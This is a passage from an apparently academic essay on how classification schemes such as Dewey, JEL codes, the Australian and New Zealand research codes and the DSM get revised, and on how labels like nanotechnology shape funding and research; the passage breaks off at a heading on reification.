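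It is harder to judge whether Dewey's survival is inefficient. *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)*, a critical account, describes Dewey as the world's most used library scheme and notes a long history of attempts to introduce better ones. But at the rates above, a public library with 100,000 books would pay between $213,000 and $837,000 to replace it. Readers might gain very little from the change if most of them look up a book in the catalogue and walk to the shelf.

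Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is weaker where the people who pay are not the people who benefit. A library pays for relabelling out of its budget but cannot charge readers for the time they save, so a worthwhile change might never happen. Some known faults did last a long time. According to OCLC's *New Features*, the editors finished a two-edition plan to reduce Christian bias in the religion class only in the twenty-second edition, in 2003. Putting computing at 001.6 was more forgivable, since the editors could hardly have predicted how many books would be written about it.

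The JEL codes fit Arthur's model less well because they have a single owner. In 1991 the AEA could change its own database and publish the new list without getting thousands of economists to agree to switch. The codes have since spread to other publishers' journals, online archives and job advertisements, which makes another large revision harder. *Journal of Economic Literature codes classification system (JEL)*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the AEA considered a large revision in 2013 but made only small changes over the next nine years.

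This could be lock-in, but revision may also bring less benefit now that economists can search the text of papers. The current list has no class named for artificial intelligence. Someone who studies its effect on jobs can combine O33 (technological change) with J23 (labour demand), and readers can search for "artificial intelligence" directly. The missing class would matter more to an analyst counting such papers by code alone.

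### Making revision cheaper

Editors can make a scheme easier to revise by giving each item an identifier that doesn't depend on its place in the scheme. A Dewey number both describes a book's subject and determines where it stands, so changing one affects the other. At Dundee, each book also had a barcode that stayed the same, which staff used to match the book to its new label. The catalogue kept both the old and new numbers. PhySH gives concepts permanent identifiers for the same purpose.

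Retiring a class without erasing it also helps. Dewey's editors print a discontinued number in square brackets, sometimes with directions to its replacement. The eighteenth edition listed [574.55] for ecological communities and referred cataloguers to 574.524. A librarian who finds the old number on a spine can then work out what it meant. Reusing a retired number is riskier, because old and new items with the same label will be about different things. Marmara University's *JEL Sınıflandırması*, an older copy of the economics codes, lists behavioural economics under D03. The subject now has its own group, D9, and the AEA has left D03 vacant.

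Each label should include the date or edition of its scheme. Dundee's contractor imported Dewey numbers from other libraries, and some came from older editions than the one the university wanted. Dated versions also let people see what has changed. The AEA's current list marks every code added or changed since July 2025.

A correspondence table shows which classes of a new scheme match which classes of the old one. The AEA published one for the JEL codes in 1991. Such a table can translate a class that has only changed its number, but it doesn't show where each paper from the old theory class belongs when there are about 40 possibilities.

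An analyst who needs only totals can reclassify a sample instead of every paper. Suppose an old class has 1,000 papers, and a random sample of 100 contains 60 on microeconomics, 30 on macroeconomics and 10 on methods. The best estimates for the whole class are then 600, 300 and 100. The margin of error on the largest share is about ten percentage points, and a larger sample would reduce it. Estimates like these can keep a series of statistics going across a revision, such as the 2020 renumbering of research codes in Australia and New Zealand. Sampling doesn't help a reader who wants to find all the macroeconomics papers, because someone still has to classify the other 900.

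## Australia and New Zealand: official research categories and new interdisciplinary fields

Dewey numbers and JEL codes mainly help people find things. The Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification (ANZSRC) also affects funding, because government agencies use it to measure research spending and to help them award grants. The agencies revised it between 2018 and 2020, and the hardest questions concerned research that did not belong to a single discipline.

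### Three schemes with two uses

The two countries' statistical agencies first published the *Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification (ANZSRC)* in 2008. It consists of three separate schemes. The examples below come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' publication of the classification.

| Scheme | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | The kind of research, in four categories | Applied research |
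| Fields of research | The domain of knowledge or the methods | 31 Biological sciences → 3103 Ecology → 310301 Behavioural ecology |
| Socio-economic objectives | The intended purpose | 20 Health → 2003 Provision of health and support services → 200307 Nursing |

The three schemes work like facets, and two of them are hierarchical. For example, a project on the feeding habits of mosquitoes could be classified as applied research in behavioural ecology with a health objective. In the fields of research scheme, two-digit codes stand for divisions, four-digit codes for groups and six-digit codes for fields.

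Statisticians use ANZSRC in their surveys of research and development. The Australian Research Council, which funds university research, uses ANZSRC's fields of research to handle grant applications. It also used them to define disciplines in Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), a national evaluation of universities. Several New Zealand funders use these fields to support their decisions.

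In its paper on the outcome of the review, the Australian Research Council (2020) states that the classification is mainly for statistics but accepts that other users need categories that reflect current research. These needs conflict because statisticians want stable categories.

Most Australian reports give figures only for divisions and groups, as Queensland University of Technology's *Submission on the Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification Review 2019* (2019) pointed out. A subject that has only a six-digit field therefore does not appear separately in most published tables, even though it has a code.

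### How the agencies revised the list

The two statistical agencies, the research council and New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) ran the review together.

1. They announced it in June 2018 and published a discussion paper in February 2019. They received 237 submissions with more than 2,500 suggestions.
2. They sorted the suggestions by division. If a change was simple, consistent with the review's principles and largely undisputed, they usually adopted it without further analysis.
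3. They judged the remaining suggestions by a ranked list of criteria.
4. In November 2019 they published a draft, which drew another 238 submissions and more than 3,500 comments on individual codes. They then reversed some of their changes.
5. They published the new edition on 30 June 2020.

The ranked criteria, from most to least important, were:

1. the views of representative bodies, such as academies and deans' councils
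2. evidence that researchers already organised themselves in the proposed way, for example in institutes, associations or conferences
3. the effect on the structure of ANZSRC
4. agreement with international standards
5. evidence of "alignment of expertise"
6. the volume of publications, which the reviewers used sparingly

This order helped well-organised disciplines. Creative arts deans had long objected that performing arts and creative writing shared a code. Their council took a leading role in the redesign, according to Creative Matters' *ANZSRC review delivers new Field of Research codes for Creative Arts*. The Australian Historical Association's *Change to ANZSRC codes* reports that the review accepted most of the association's suggestions. History now has several separate fields, including digital, environmental and gender history.

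Representative bodies know their subjects, and publication counts would have been unfair to disciplines that publish little. But these bodies also have an interest in getting more codes for their members. A new field may have no academy or deans' council to represent it, so its members would have to rely on the second criterion. If such a field publishes a lot, it could more easily meet the PhySH test of dozens of papers a year.

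The fields of research have grown mostly at the lowest level. The 1998 figures are for the Australian scheme that preceded ANZSRC.

| Edition | Divisions | Middle level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24 | 139 | 898 |
| 2008 | 22 | 157 | 1,238 |
| 2020 | 23 | 213 | 1,967 |

The number of six-digit fields, the lowest level, grew by 38% and then by 59%, while the number of divisions hardly changed. Adding a six-digit field satisfies the people who asked for it and has little effect on statistics that report only divisions and groups. But growth was not inevitable, since the same review cut the number of socio-economic objectives from 847 to 840.

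Changes at the division level were more disruptive. The reviewers split medical and health sciences into two divisions, abolished the technology division, and moved its groups to other divisions. Medical biotechnology, for example, went to biomedical and clinical sciences. The reviewers numbered the new divisions from 30 upwards so that no old division number would take on a new meaning, and published tables matching the old categories to the new ones.

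Queensland University of Technology expected to update its databases and, if the next evaluation took place in 2021, to recode publications from 2014 to 2016 that it had already submitted. The Economic Society of Australia's *Australian & NZ Standard Research Classification 2020* notes that each organisation could decide when to adopt the new codes, so figures from different organisations might not be comparable for a time.

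### No special place for interdisciplinary research

The agencies asked how ANZSRC could better handle interdisciplinary research and concluded that no change to its structure would solve the problem. They were following United Nations guidelines for statistical classifications, which require categories to be mutually exclusive, and a class for work that combines physics and mathematics would overlap with the classes for both.

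Some combinations do have their own field, such as health economics, but the scheme has to put each in a single division. Queensland University of Technology suggested joining codes instead. A project in mathematics and physics could be coded 01-02, using the two divisions' numbers in the 2008 edition. The university also suggested considering whether to replace the cancer genetics field with the joined codes for cancer and genetics. Joining codes is close to how PhySH works, but the university acknowledged that the joined codes would vary in length and that people would have to rethink how they reported research.

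The review relied on a simpler method. Users can give a project several codes or divide it among them by percentage. Suppose 100 projects in one field cost $1 million each, and each is 60% computing and 40% law. The national totals would include $60 million for computing and $40 million for law. This counts each dollar only once, but nobody could tell from the totals that a $100 million field existed.

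An analyst with the project records could search for this combination of codes. As with PhySH terms, the results would also include unrelated projects, such as software for scheduling court hearings.

Coding rules can add further differences. The Australian Research Council's *Quick guide assigning Indigenous studies FoR codes to ERA outputs* (2022) says that universities had to give each publication one to three four-digit codes for ERA. James Cook University's *Fields of Research (FoR)* tells researchers to start with the division that covers the largest part of a project, then choose a group within it. A researcher who stops after the first code will record only the dominant discipline.

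### Indigenous studies gets its own division

Indigenous research crosses many disciplines, and in the 2008 edition nearly all its codes were six-digit fields. MBIE (2019) counted 15 fields for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander research across nine divisions, 21 for Māori research across ten, and 11 for research on Pacific Peoples across eight. For example, Aboriginal law was under law, and Aboriginal health was under medical and health sciences. ANZSRC included an alternative list that brought these fields together, but it did not help agencies that collected data only by division or group.

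The existing fields also left gaps. Between 2009 and 2018 the Australian Research Council awarded 660 grants that involved Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander research. Their main subjects were in 63 groups, 49 of which had no field for such research. About 780 people in the council's database claimed expertise in at least one of the 15 fields, nearly as many as the 793 in economics.

Those consulted discussed three main options:

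- The agencies could promote the existing fields to groups but leave them in their old divisions. Indigenous experts strongly opposed this because they considered Indigenous research a domain of knowledge with its own methods. It would also have made no difference to statistics that used only divisions.
- They could create a new division and cross-reference it to others, so that a project on Aboriginal health could appear under both Indigenous research and health. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander experts preferred this option, but the statistical agencies rejected it because the categories would no longer be mutually exclusive.
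- They could create the division without cross-references. Indigenous experts supported this as the best feasible choice, and the agencies adopted it.

Some people also suggested a flag that users could add to any field. It would have worked like an extra facet, since a flagged health project would have stayed in health and also counted as Indigenous research. MBIE reports a strong preference for the other options. A flag would have made Indigenous research easier to count, but it would not have recognised a separate domain of knowledge.

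The draft division had 323 fields and 67 groups: 22 each for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander, Māori and Pacific Peoples research, plus one for other Indigenous research. Several respondents warned that many groups would contain too little research to analyse, which would leave that research as hard to see as before. After consulting Indigenous experts, the agencies reduced the groups to 20, with six for each of the three main areas, one for broader Indigenous data, methodologies and global studies, and one residual category.

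Other respondents asked whether the division was for research about Indigenous peoples or by them. The agencies added a definition stating that the code depends on the subject of the research, regardless of who does it.

A separate division has a drawback for the disciplines that used to contain this research. MBIE warned that estimates for health and education would change once Indigenous projects moved out of them. Researchers worried that the new code would distance them from their other discipline, such as archaeology. The agencies again recommended using several codes, which gives users some of the flexibility of cross-references without making the scheme's categories overlap.

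### Grant applications that combine distant fields

Applicants to the Australian Research Council have to choose field codes, which researchers can use to study how interdisciplinary proposals fare. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua analysed all 18,476 proposals to the council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014 in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016). The programme covers fundamental research in every discipline and funded about 15–20% of proposals.

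Each applicant had chosen one or more of the 1,238 fields and given each a percentage. Bromham and colleagues turned these choices into a score between 0 and 1, using a measure that biologists developed for comparing the variety of species in different places. The tree of research fields took the place of an evolutionary tree. For a proposal with two codes, the measure works out as

D = 4pqd,

where p and q are the shares of the two codes and d is the distance between them on the tree, from 0 to 1. Suppose that d is 1 for fields in different divisions and 1/3 for fields in the same group. An even split between a field in biology and one in art scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. A 90–10 split between the same two fields scores 0.36, and an even split between two fields in one group scores 0.33.

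The higher the score, the less often the council funded the proposal. The fitted relationship was

probability of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403D)).

This gives 20.5% for a proposal in a single field (D = 0) and 14.7% for one that evenly mixes very distant fields (D = 1), a reduction of more than a quarter.

Bromham and colleagues found that the relationship remained after they accounted for the year, the number of codes, the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. They also considered whether a mixed proposal's success rate just fell between those of its fields. If so, mixing should have helped applicants from less successful fields, but the success rate dropped in nearly every division. Proposals that used words such as "interdisciplinary" also did worse.

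The study had no independent measure of proposal quality, so it doesn't prove that reviewers were biased. Interdisciplinary proposals might have been less focused on average, or harder to explain. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, suggests that reviewers from one discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a project plans to combine several. This is plausible, but researchers would need to compare different review methods to show how much it matters.

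The score also depends on where the classifiers put each field. In the 2008 tree, medical biotechnology was in the technology division, so a proposal combining it with another medical field spanned two divisions. Since 2020 both fields have been in one division, so the same proposal would get a lower score. Bromham and colleagues point out that analysts could instead calculate distances from how often applicants choose two codes together.

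Evaluations of finished research can also disadvantage interdisciplinary work. Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011), in *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, compared three British centres for innovation studies, a field that draws on several disciplines, with three leading business schools. The centres expected a business and management panel to evaluate them, and business schools commonly prepared for such evaluations using a journal ranking. The ranking's top tier contained only 21 journals, mostly in management, business and finance, while lower tiers covered a wider range of subjects.

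| Unit | Type | Average journal rank (1–5) | Citations per paper | Adjusted citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Innovation studies | 2.82 | 2.69 | 0.18 |
| Sussex | Innovation studies | 2.65 | 5.11 | 0.12 |
| Manchester | Innovation studies | 2.54 | 3.50 | 0.09 |
| Imperial College | Business school | 3.36 | 5.30 | 0.13 |
| Warwick | Business school | 3.01 | 2.91 | 0.07 |
| London | Business school | 3.92 | 5.04 | 0.11 |

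The last column divides each citation by the number of references in the citing paper, because citations from papers with long bibliographies are easier to get. All three business schools did better than the innovation centres on journal rank, but Edinburgh came first on adjusted citations. London and Imperial College were slightly ahead under another common adjustment, which compares papers with others in their field.

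The comparison covers only six units and the citation averages are imprecise, so it supports the claim that the choice of measure can change the order better than it supports any one order. That choice could still have a large effect on funding. Under the British funding formula, the best work earned nine times as much as work two grades lower. Rafols and colleagues calculated that London's lead over Manchester of about 50% on journal rank would grow to about 120% in funding.

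### How Dimensions moved to the new codes

Dimensions, a database owned by the company Digital Science, uses ANZSRC well beyond the two countries. It classifies publications, grants, patents and other documents individually, because many have no journal whose subject they could take. When the 2020 edition appeared, Digital Science had to reclassify a collection that included over 100 million journal articles. *Recategorising research* (2022) explains how it did so.

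About 80% of the old codes matched a new one directly. The others had split, merged or had no predecessor, and there were no documents with the new codes from which a program could learn. The company therefore built a training set in several steps:

1. It started with about 60,000 Australian grants that already had 2008 codes, and gave each grant's four-digit codes to the publications that the grant had funded.
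2. It checked these labels against clusters of papers that cite one another. It kept a label only if more than 1% of the papers with that code were in the same cluster as the publication. This left almost 440,000 pairs of publications and codes.
3. It added papers from journals whose titles matched a code, such as the *Journal of Medical Microbiology*, and over 130,000 labels from two universities that had classified their own publications by hand.
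4. It used the official correspondence table and the clusters to translate the old codes. Papers with the same old code could receive different new codes if they were in different clusters. This step covered another 4.7 million publications.
5. For 42 groups that none of these methods could handle, it wrote searches for words in titles and abstracts. Australian coding experts then reviewed the difficult areas.

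The company trained a program on the words in these documents and used it to classify the whole database. The share of journal articles with at least one code rose from 77.5% to 80.7%. This increase does not show that the program classified articles correctly, and *Recategorising research* does not report a detailed test of accuracy.

Early versions of the program gave every publication a single code, because each training document had only one. This would have hidden interdisciplinary work. The program was also biased toward fields of equal size, because the company had tried to include similar numbers of examples for every code. Engineers adjusted the training set to correct both problems. Some circularity remained, because the company had used its old automatic labels to filter the new ones.

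Reclassification also affected disciplines that the official review had barely changed. The review altered mathematics only at the six-digit level, but only 54.4% of the articles in the old mathematics division went to the new mathematics division. About 14% went to engineering and a similar share to physical sciences. *Recategorising research* attributes such movements largely to the improved program. An analyst comparing old and new totals could therefore mistake the effects of new software for a change in research.

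The new Indigenous studies division fared worst because its categories were narrow and specific to Australia and New Zealand, and the company could not find enough examples to train the program. Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Fields of Research (FoR) classification system?* confirms that the database omits the division, along with the "other" groups, leaving 22 divisions instead of 23. The official revision made Indigenous research visible at the level that most statistics use, but Dimensions users still cannot see it at that level.

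### Which codes AI safety research would get

ANZSRC has no field called AI safety or AI alignment. Its computing division has groups for artificial intelligence (4602) and machine learning (4611), and the second includes a field for adversarial machine learning (461101), which suits work on adversarial robustness. Research on biased or opaque systems could go in *460805. Fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems*, which the University of Southern Queensland lists under human-centred computing. A study of AI regulation might belong in the law division, and one on the moral status of AI systems in philosophy.

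None of these codes identifies safety research. Adversarial machine learning includes work with other aims, and people can interpret broad titles, such as that of 460805, in unexpected ways. The only item under 460805 in James Cook University's repository of 62,455 items was a paper about blockchains.

The structure of ANZSRC adds to the difficulty. It classifies knowledge and methods under fields of research, and purposes under socio-economic objectives. Much AI safety research shares the purpose of preventing harm but uses the methods of several disciplines, so an objective for preventing harm from AI would fit the scheme better than a new field would. But the Australian Research Council uses the objectives only for reporting, so a new objective would help it sort grant applications less than a new field would.

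AI safety was probably still too small to attract much attention during the last review, which held its main consultation in 2019. Neither the Australian Research Council nor the Australian Bureau of Statistics has announced another review. The only changes the bureau lists since the 2020 release are minor corrections to labels and spelling, made in October 2025. Queensland University of Technology had recommended minor reviews every five years, but the last two editions appeared ten and twelve years after their predecessors. At that pace, AI safety would not get its own code until at least 2030.

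## Nanotechnology: one label shared by groups with different aims

The Australian and New Zealand agencies wanted every user to apply a research code in the same way. But groups can also cooperate under a shared name that each understands differently, as chemists, physicists, officials and investors did with nanotechnology. The sociological theory of this kind of cooperation began with a study of a natural history museum in California.

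### A museum that served several groups

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939. Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. They depended on people with quite different aims.

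| Participant | What they wanted | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Grinnell | Evidence of how changing environments drive evolution | A research plan and rules for collecting |
| Annie Alexander | A record of California's disappearing wildlife | Money, daily oversight and over 20,000 specimens |
| Amateur collectors | Time outdoors, a part in science and support for conservation | Specimens and field notes |
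| Trappers | Money | Animals that were hard to catch |
| University administrators | Prestige and funding | A home for the museum |

Grinnell needed to know exactly where each animal had lived, which didn't matter to a trapper selling skins. Alexander complained in a letter that trappers kept breaking skulls by hitting animals on the head, and that they resented the extra care she wanted in skinning.

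Grinnell standardised how people collected and left their reasons alone. Collectors filled in a form for each animal and described its habitat in a notebook with a set format. His instructions asked for the altitude and county of capture, and even for proper punctuation. An amateur could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory, and museum staff could then turn the specimens into evidence:

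1. They listed the species found at each place.
2. They grouped species that had similar ranges and mapped the groups.
3. They made separate maps of conditions such as temperature and rainfall.
4. They laid the maps over one another to see which conditions best matched the limits of each group's range.

Most collectors took no part in these later steps. They already had what they wanted from the expedition, and Alexander had her record of California's wildlife.

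Star and Griesemer introduced the term boundary object for a thing or idea that several groups share in this way. It is loose enough for each group to use differently but stable enough to keep them cooperating. They found four types at the museum:

- A repository is an ordered collection, such as the museum's specimens. People can take what they need from it without agreeing on a purpose.
- An ideal type is a simplified description that fits no single case exactly. The idea of a species, for example, was useful to both amateurs and professionals.
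- Coincident boundaries are a shared outline with different contents. Amateurs' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while biologists' maps of the same state showed ecological zones.
- A standardized form collects the same information from people working in different places.

Shared objects explain only part of the cooperation. The trappers took part for cash, and the university accepted the museum as long as Alexander paid for it. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that their account favours the managers, whose letters were easier to find than records of the other participants. The trappers may have found the arrangement less harmonious than the account suggests.

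### When a shared term is a boundary object

The idea became so popular that audiences kept asking Star whether everything was a boundary object. In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010; also in the German collection *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*, 2017), Star complained that people had concentrated on one part of the definition, that groups can interpret the same thing differently. This is true of almost anything, but the essay gives two further conditions. The object must come from a practical need to share information or work together, and the groups must move back and forth between a vague version they share and more precise versions they adapt to their own work.

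Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context* describes one of Star's examples, the American flag. Star thought it uninteresting to call the flag a boundary object just because people disagree about its meaning, and more useful to study the people whose work brings them together around it.

By these conditions, a joint research programme is a better candidate for a boundary object than the word "nanotechnology", which does not qualify merely because a chemist and an investor mean different things by it. Officials and scientists have to agree on a call for proposals, and each laboratory then turns the call's broad wording into a specific experiment. In a passage that Moore quotes, Star adds that administrators often try to control this movement between vague and precise versions by standardising them. Funders do something similar when they write an official definition of a field.

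### How nanotechnology became an umbrella term

Nanotechnology usually means work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Size is a consistent principle of division, but it groups together work that is usually classified separately. A chemist's catalyst, a layer in a computer chip and a particle that carries a drug can all fall within this range, although the people who study them may use different methods and read different journals.

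Much nanotechnology research already had other names. Schummer and Baird (2004) recalled in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* that fifteen years earlier, people would have associated making nanoscale materials with synthetic chemistry or materials science.

Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, explain why a new name became useful. An umbrella term links several areas of research to one another and, as a group, to a public goal. Scientists use it to offer policymakers one large promise instead of many small projects. Policymakers, who have to justify their budgets, look for promising fields to support. Once both sides commit to the same term, money and institutions follow, and researchers who avoid the term are at a disadvantage.

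For nanotechnology this happened in 2000, when President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. Britain had already started a national initiative in 1986, Switzerland had a funding programme by 1994, and Germany and Sweden had programmes by 1996. But these earlier programmes supported fairly specific topics, and many scientists were happy to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry.

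The larger vision came from Eric Drexler, a writer whose Foresight Institute promoted "molecular manufacturing". Mihail Roco, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, then brought government agencies together in 1997 to discuss their scattered projects. A working group spent the next year developing the plan that became the initiative. The initiative made extravagant promises, and Kuch reports in *When the Spell Breaks* that early official calls for proposals described the nanoscale as "magic scale".

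Other governments compared their spending with America's and argued that they must not fall behind. Rip and Voß contrast this with research on sustainability, where several names competed and no single announcement decided between them. A government could present nanotechnology as a way to help its own economy, whereas the benefits of sustainability research would be global, so national funders first had to agree on who would pay.

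### Evidence that people relabelled their work

A 2016 Slate essay quotes a researcher who called nanotechnology "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". Chemists, physicists and materials scientists became nanotechnologists almost overnight, at least in public. *'Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology'*, an earlier article, observes that researchers in almost every science and engineering discipline were relabelling their latest work "nano". It found little that was both new and common to these projects, and no remarkable degree of collaboration between disciplines.

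Some of the relabelling was retrospective. Histories of nanotechnology list two Nobel Prizes among its early achievements: the 1986 physics prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image individual atoms, and the 1996 chemistry prize for fullerenes, the carbon molecules that had ten places in the old physics codes. Rip and Voß found no mention of nanotechnology in the 1986 press release or the winners' lecture. The winners described their microscope as a contribution to surface science. The 1996 chemistry laureates mentioned nanotechnology but concentrated on the science of fullerenes.

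Research centres had already begun to add "nanotechnology" to their names before the American initiative, which reinforced the trend. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010, of which 142 were still publishing. The label spread quickly, but the new journals may have printed papers that older ones would have accepted under another heading.

*Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) gives the most systematic account of who joined the field, covering five communities from the early 1980s to 2005. Grodal treats futurists and government officials as the core of the field, and scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers as the periphery. The core groups at first welcomed a broad definition because it brought in money and attention. The money then attracted the other groups, who claimed membership and stretched the definition further. When these newcomers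 eventually threatened the core groups' identity and access to resources, the core groups tried to narrow the field again.

Companies also had to decide whether to use the label. *Hedging your bets* (Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, 2013), cited in *Approval in Nanotechnology Patents*, treats executives' use of the label as a market strategy. A company's description of itself is therefore weak evidence of what its laboratories do.

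These sources leave little doubt that relabelling was common. Interviews and recollections can reveal people's motives, but they can't measure how much of the growth came from relabelling. Schummer and Baird wrote that as much as 10% of the work in some disciplines had become nanotechnology by 2004, but this total could include both new projects and old ones with new names.

### Telling a new name from new research

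An analyst could separate the two by applying one fixed definition to papers from before and after a programme began. The definition might require, for example, that a paper study a structure smaller than 100 nanometres and that its results depend on that size. People or software could apply it with every "nano" removed from the text, so that the label would not influence the classification.

Let N be the number of papers that pass the test, and s the share of them whose authors use the word "nanotechnology". The number of labelled papers is then L = N × s. Here is an example with invented figures:

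| | Before the programme | After the programme | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that pass the test (N) | 4,000 | 5,000 | × 1.25 |
| Share that use the label (s) | 25% | 80% | × 3.2 |
| Labelled papers (L) | 1,000 | 4,000 | × 4 |

Someone who searched for the word would report that the field had quadrupled, although the research had grown by only a quarter. If authors had kept their old habits, 1,250 of the 5,000 later papers (25%) would have had the label. The other 2,750 labelled papers reflect the change in what authors called their work. The analyst would also have to count papers that use the word but fail the test, since these further inflate the number of search results.

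Even this method could miss a change of direction within nanoscale research. An analyst could look for one by following the same scientists over time. If a chemist's paper titles begin to include "nano" but the materials, instruments, co-authors and cited literature stay the same, the chemist has probably only changed the label. New instruments and collaborators from other disciplines would suggest a real change in the work, especially if the cited literature changed as well.

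It would be harder to show that the programme caused the change. Better microscopes may have led scientists to work on smaller structures even without a national initiative. Countries started their programmes at different times, so an analyst could check whether research changed soon after each start date. The analyst could also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have been similar beforehand.

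The test could also miss relevant old papers, because a chemist in 1975 may have worked with particles of the right size without measuring them or mentioning their size in print. Missing these papers would make the later growth look larger than it was.

A change of name can also change the research. Rip and Voß report productive interdisciplinary work on nanoscale objects, and they expect some of the new institutes and journals to outlast the enthusiasm that created them. A physicist who joins a renamed institute for the money may meet a biologist there and start a project that neither would have planned alone. This would be a case of performativity, in which using a description tends to make the world more like it. An analyst who stopped counting soon after the announcement would find mostly relabelling and miss this later effect.

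### What a vague label gains and costs

The clearest benefit of the shared label was that it brought different groups together. The American initiative united many government agencies that did not usually cooperate on science funding. In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, Harper recalls organising conferences where microscope makers, officials, investors and university researchers met. A narrower name would have given some of them no reason to attend.

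The label's vagueness also let people cooperate before they had settled their differences. Richard Smalley, who shared the Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, became a critic of Drexler's molecular manufacturing but acknowledged that Drexler's vision and meetings had inspired him. In the early years, scientists could use the new funding to keep working on much the same questions as before, which benefited them but less clearly benefited taxpayers.

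Large counts of members, articles and grants also help persuade outsiders that a new field is real, as Wry, Lounsbury and Glynn (2011) point out in *Legitimating Nascent Collective Identities*. But as more kinds of people join, outsiders may find it harder to understand what the members have in common. The field's supporters therefore have a reason to accept inflated counts at first, even if those counts later make the field less credible.

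Economic forecasts were easy to inflate too. Britain's research councils cited an estimate that products using nanotechnology would contribute $1 trillion to the world economy by 2015. Such products included tyres and tennis racquets. If a $200 racquet contains $5 of nanomaterial, counting the racquet's full price gives a figure 40 times as large as counting the material alone. Major innovations arrived slowly, and venture capitalists began to withdraw after the initial enthusiasm.

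Once the nanotechnology label brought funding, it mattered who could use it. Supporters of the official programme began to dismiss molecular manufacturing as science fiction. Drexler replied that their work was superficial and that his was the real nanotechnology, but he lost the argument. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, found that media coverage had amplified the dispute and made Drexler and Smalley the representatives of two opposed views. In their account, deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology is political and has consequences for funding and legislation. People have similar disputes about what counts as AI safety.

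Scientists could not use the popular appeal of Drexler's ideas without accepting what came with it. Granqvist and Laurila, who studied the same American field, concluded that using ideas from popular culture made science more vulnerable to outside intervention and limited scientists' ability to control the field's boundary.

The label also exposed unrelated projects to the same worries about safety. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* describes Maria Powell's interviews with nanoscientists, mostly physicists and chemists. They had been doing such work for years and were frustrated that the public saw it as new and therefore risky. Their complaint is understandable, but funders had promised a new industrial revolution, and it was hard to convince regulators that the work was routine while advertising it to investors as revolutionary. The European Commission began to write "nanotechnologies"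 in the plural, partly because the singular made very different materials sound like one thing to regulate.

Funders eventually asked for more in return. The Dutch programme NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to connect much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on research related to risks. Scientists might have met the first demand by describing old projects in new terms. The second is easier to check, because an auditor can see whether the money went to toxicologists or to laboratories that were already funded.

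Funders can reduce some of these problems by keeping the broad label for the programme and recording separately what each project involves. A grant could be part of a nanotechnology initiative and also be tagged by material, technique and intended use. Officials would keep the coalition that the broad name brought together, and analysts could still find out how much of the work was new.

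## Psychiatry: a diagnostic manual that came to govern research grants

The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's list of mental disorders and the criteria for diagnosing them. Doctors use it to choose treatments, and US insurers use it to decide what to pay for. After 1980 it also came to control much of psychiatric research, because reviewers of grants and papers expected researchers to use its categories. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the world's largest funder of mental health research, eventually tried to loosen that control with its own framework.

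The DSM affected research more deeply than nanotechnology funding did. Chemists could often satisfy a nanotechnology funder by relabelling their work, whereas the DSM's categories determined which patients a psychiatrist recruited and what counted as a successful treatment. Philosophers and sociologists have described three mechanisms by which a classification can have such effects: looping, reification and performativity. People often confuse them, but each requires different evidence.

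### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for what happens when people respond to the way experts classify them. A loop has roughly five steps:

1. Experts define a kind of person and describe what such people are like.
2. Clinics, schools, courts or insurers begin to treat people according to the description.
3. The people learn about it. Some adopt it and others resist it, and either response may change how they behave.
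4. Experts study them again and find that the old description no longer fits.
5. The experts revise the description, and people begin to respond to the new version.

One of Hacking's main examples is multiple personality. *Making Up People* (2006) describes how a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970. Their first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists came to see having many personalities as a standard symptom and encouraged patients to find more. The DSM included the disorder in 1980 and renamed it dissociative identity disorder in 1994.

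The rising average does not prove there was a loop, because therapists may have counted more generously or specialists may have seen more severe cases. A historian would also need evidence that patients knew about the diagnosis and changed because of it.

Hacking contrasted people with things like quarks, which are unaffected by what physicists call them. Critics doubt that the contrast is so sharp, because classifying bacteria can change them too. Doctors attack a bacterium they classify as dangerous with antibiotics, and the survivors may evolve resistance. Hacking replied that bacteria don't know how doctors classify them. But Rachel Cooper argued in *Why Hacking Is Wrong About Human Kinds* (2004) that such feedback does not prevent a kind of person from being a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone has named it. Muhammad Ali Khalidi argued in *Interactive Kinds* (2010)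 that some nonhuman kinds also change once people have a concept of them.

Jonathan Tsou (2007) objected that Hacking did not make clear whether his account was about classifications or the people classified. If psychiatrists rewrite the criteria for depression, they change the description but not necessarily the patients. Tsou also argued that a disorder such as schizophrenia can have a regular biological basis even though people who have it are aware of the diagnosis. A loop might then change how patients understand and express their illness without changing its biology.

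### Reification

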